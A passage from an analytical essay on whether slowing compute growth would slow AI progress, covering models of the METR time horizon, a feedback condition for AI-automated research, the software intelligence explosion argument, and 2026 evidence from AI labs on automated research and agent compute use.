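λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows at the same rate as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute stops growing, each improvement makes the next one harder, and the growth rate of A falls towards zero.

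If experiments and training runs keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, and F is a power law with exponent γ, the two equations combine into a simple rule:

growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the research compute makes the horizon about 7.7 times longer. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and so would the horizon's.

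The paper applies the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in the press in September 2025. Under those projections, compute growth stays near its historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. The horizon reaches one month of human work in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the one-month milestone is delayed by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth has slowed. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability is delayed by only two years.

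The evidence for the rule is weaker than the dates suggest. Whitfill and colleagues checked that the horizon rises as a power of training compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share a training method. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after correcting for each model's split of compute between parameters and data. But they estimated most of the horizons indirectly from other benchmarks, and the largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. When they fitted a curve instead, the projected delay to the one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. METR's measure also has critics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses the results on METR's 228 software tasks with different statistical models.

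A larger weakness is that this check covers only the first equation. The link between experimental compute and better methods is an assumption that can't be confirmed from the historical record, because both grew steadily throughout.

### Loosening the link between compute and methods

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which both researchers' labour and compute help improve methods. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They don't report a version in which methods improve regardless of compute, but their equations allow a rough estimate of the result. The table starts from fourfold yearly growth in compute. Its last row assumes that methods keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the paper's estimate of the recent rate.

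| What better methods depend on | Slowdown in horizon growth if compute grows 2.5-fold instead of 4-fold | Slowdown if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 34% | 100% |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 29% | 86% |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 3-fold a year | 24% | 72% |
| Neither | 18% | 53% |

How much better methods depend on compute for experiments matters much more if compute stops growing than if it slows, as chip supply makes likely. With 2.5-fold growth in compute, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 10.6 months if methods depended entirely on experiments, and every 8.5 months if they didn't depend on compute at all. Either slowdown would be noticeable, but progress would continue. If compute stopped growing, progress would eventually stop under the first assumption and continue at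 about half speed under the second.

The last row is probably too optimistic, since the developers who know most about research spend far more compute on experiments than on final runs. It also assumes that new methods work as well on a fixed budget, which is doubtful if much of their benefit depends on scale. But every row omits the possibility that AI systems will do the research, which could make progress faster than the row shows. Whitfill and colleagues note that their model rules this out by assumption.

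### A feedback condition for AI research

AI progress could stop depending on growing compute if each improvement in the models sped up research enough to make the next improvement larger. Economists call this a self-sustaining acceleration if progress speeds up while outside inputs, such as staff and chips, stay constant. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee such an acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the automated researchers improve.

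Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to a product of three numbers:

r · e_R · e_C > 1

- r, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent.
- e_R is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 per cent.
- e_C is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

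They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, treating each extra point as the same proportional gain. Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, and staff and experimental compute have grown at very roughly the same rate, which makes r equal to 1. The slope of the index against training compute gives about 6.5 for e_C. The product therefore exceeds 1 if e_R is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

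The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from around that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. In 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

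At 9 per cent, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. Suppose researchers find a method that makes training 10 per cent more efficient. The resulting models speed up research enough to add another 5 or 6 per cent, which in turn adds about 3 per cent. Each round is a little over half the size of the one before, so the total gain levels off at a bit more than twice the original improvement. At 15 per cent per point, every round would be as large as the last.

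Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising, as it seems to have done so far. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were of little use to researchers, and GPT-5 helped them much more than GPT-4 did. A 9 per cent average over two years may therefore understate the current rate.

### How far the estimate could be out

The survey figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research also needs experiments, so a fourfold gain in people's own work produces a smaller gain in research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, which is about its share of training costs in one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the fourfold gain implies only about 3 per cent per point.

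The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast methods have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ. In the table, research effort still grows threefold a year and e_C is still 6.5.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
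| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, the rough estimate of 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. That row is hard to believe, because at this value of e_C a tenfold gain in efficiency would by itself add 15 points a year, which is about how fast the index has been rising from better methods and more compute together. If methods do improve tenfold a year, each improvement must raise capability by less than this value of e_C implies, and the threshold would be higher.

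The first row may be the most relevant to a freeze in compute. The 1.5-fold figure comes from the MIT experiments on small runs. If a developer with fixed compute could find only improvements of that kind, sustaining progress would require AI systems far more useful than today's.

Progress would not necessarily stop below the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the effort needed for a given percentage improvement rises in proportion to the efficiency already reached. If methods are improving threefold a year when staff and compute both freeze, efficiency grows 4.3-fold over the next three years without any help from AI. With feedback at the 9 per cent rate it grows 7.7-fold, and at exactly 15 per cent it grows 27-fold. The 9 per cent case adds about 13 points to the capability index in three years, roughly what the index gained in the eleven months that ended with GPT-5. On these rough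 numbers, progress from AI-assisted research with frozen inputs would continue at a third of its recent pace or a little less, and would still be slowing down.

### The case that software alone could be enough

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress could accelerate without any new chips. Once AI systems can do all the research that human staff now do, they argue, a developer could soon run several orders of magnitude more of these systems than there are leading human researchers, so progress would jump immediately.

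Whether it then kept accelerating would depend on two opposing forces. Better software lets the same chips run more and better automated researchers, but the easiest improvements get used up first. Drawing on several studies, Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, counting gains in both training and running models. They think this is probably faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which would mean that r, in Cunningham and colleagues' terms, is greater than 1. That is enough for each round of improvement to be larger than the last, provided AI does all the research and doubling efficiency at least doubles the research effort. Eth and Davidson conclude that the first systems able to automate all of AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

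The comparison depends on crediting past progress to the growing number of researchers, but the compute for their experiments grew too. If hardware is fixed, automation adds labour without adding chips. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 trials a week. With 99,000 automated researchers added, it could plan each trial much more carefully, but it would still run 1,000 trials a week.

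Forethought sees two major obstacles, limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, and thinks developers could plausibly get around both. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a lab can use the same compute to run twice as many trials that each reach the old level of capability, and it can finish the next model sooner.

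That answer depends on small trials being informative. It works badly if researchers have to test a method at close to the full size of a frontier run, because a run of that size uses the same number of operations however good the algorithm is. Some of the most valuable past methods showed little benefit at small scale, so an automated lab restricted to small trials might discard the next such method. But a very capable system might need fewer trials because it could predict more of the results. The main disagreement is over how much good judgement can replace experiments.

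In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using the way AI companies respond to prices. When chips become cheap relative to salaries, a company should shift its spending towards compute if the two are easy to substitute, but the mix should change little if research needs both in fairly fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

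One small test supports the sceptics. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT and compared the results with those of human contributors. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains. The test covered only one task, the agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models might well do better. Still, the result fits the idea that agents quickly use up the easy improvements.

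An acceleration could also be brief if AI is better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose two processes each take half of a training run's compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The whole run still needs just over half as much compute as before, because the other process hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, as in making code run faster, and least with new model designs, which take longer to test.

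### Evidence from the labs in 2026

The companies' own figures strongly suggest that AI now does much of their research work. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared Claude models' research decisions with people's, Mythos Preview's were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, because a researcher with an agent can produce a lot of code for an experiment that fails.

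Results on test problems are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues find from recent system cards that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, yet seldom solve complex debugging problems. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. That work was ordinary analysis rather than AI research, and a model that falls short of the standard could still help a lab a lot.

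OpenAI gave AI systems partial credit for its faster pretraining progress. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that automation has sped up a measured improvement in models, but it doesn't establish how much the AI systems contributed, and OpenAI's compute was growing at the same time.

Forecasts of fully automated AI research vary a good deal. In May 2026 Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts put the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at 20 per cent, and experienced forecasters put it at 8 per cent. These forecasts don't directly conflict, because the METR estimates are more than a year old and Clark's is about what AI will be able to do rather than how fast progress will then go. Even if a lab automated its research completely,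 a shortage of chips could still slow its progress.

### Automated researchers need chips too

AI systems that do research need inference compute, so replacing human researchers with them raises a lab's demand for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

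Growth like that can't last long on any hardware. If agents used 1 per cent of a lab's research compute and that share doubled monthly, they would use all of it in under seven months, leaving nothing for experiments or training. After that, the lab could run more agents only by getting more chips or by making each agent use less compute. Capacity for agents grows faster than raw computing power, which would help for a while.

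Very rapid growth in agent use could also make the feedback condition harder to meet. If agents have multiplied research effort several times over while methods have improved at only the usual rate, the return to research is lower than the calibration assumes, and each index point has to raise productivity by more. Some of the benefit may not have appeared yet, because models that agents helped to build take months to train and release. Cunningham and colleagues ask the labs to publish the figures that would settle this, in particular how much of their research budgets they spend on people, experiments and AI agents, and how much training compute their models have used since 2024.
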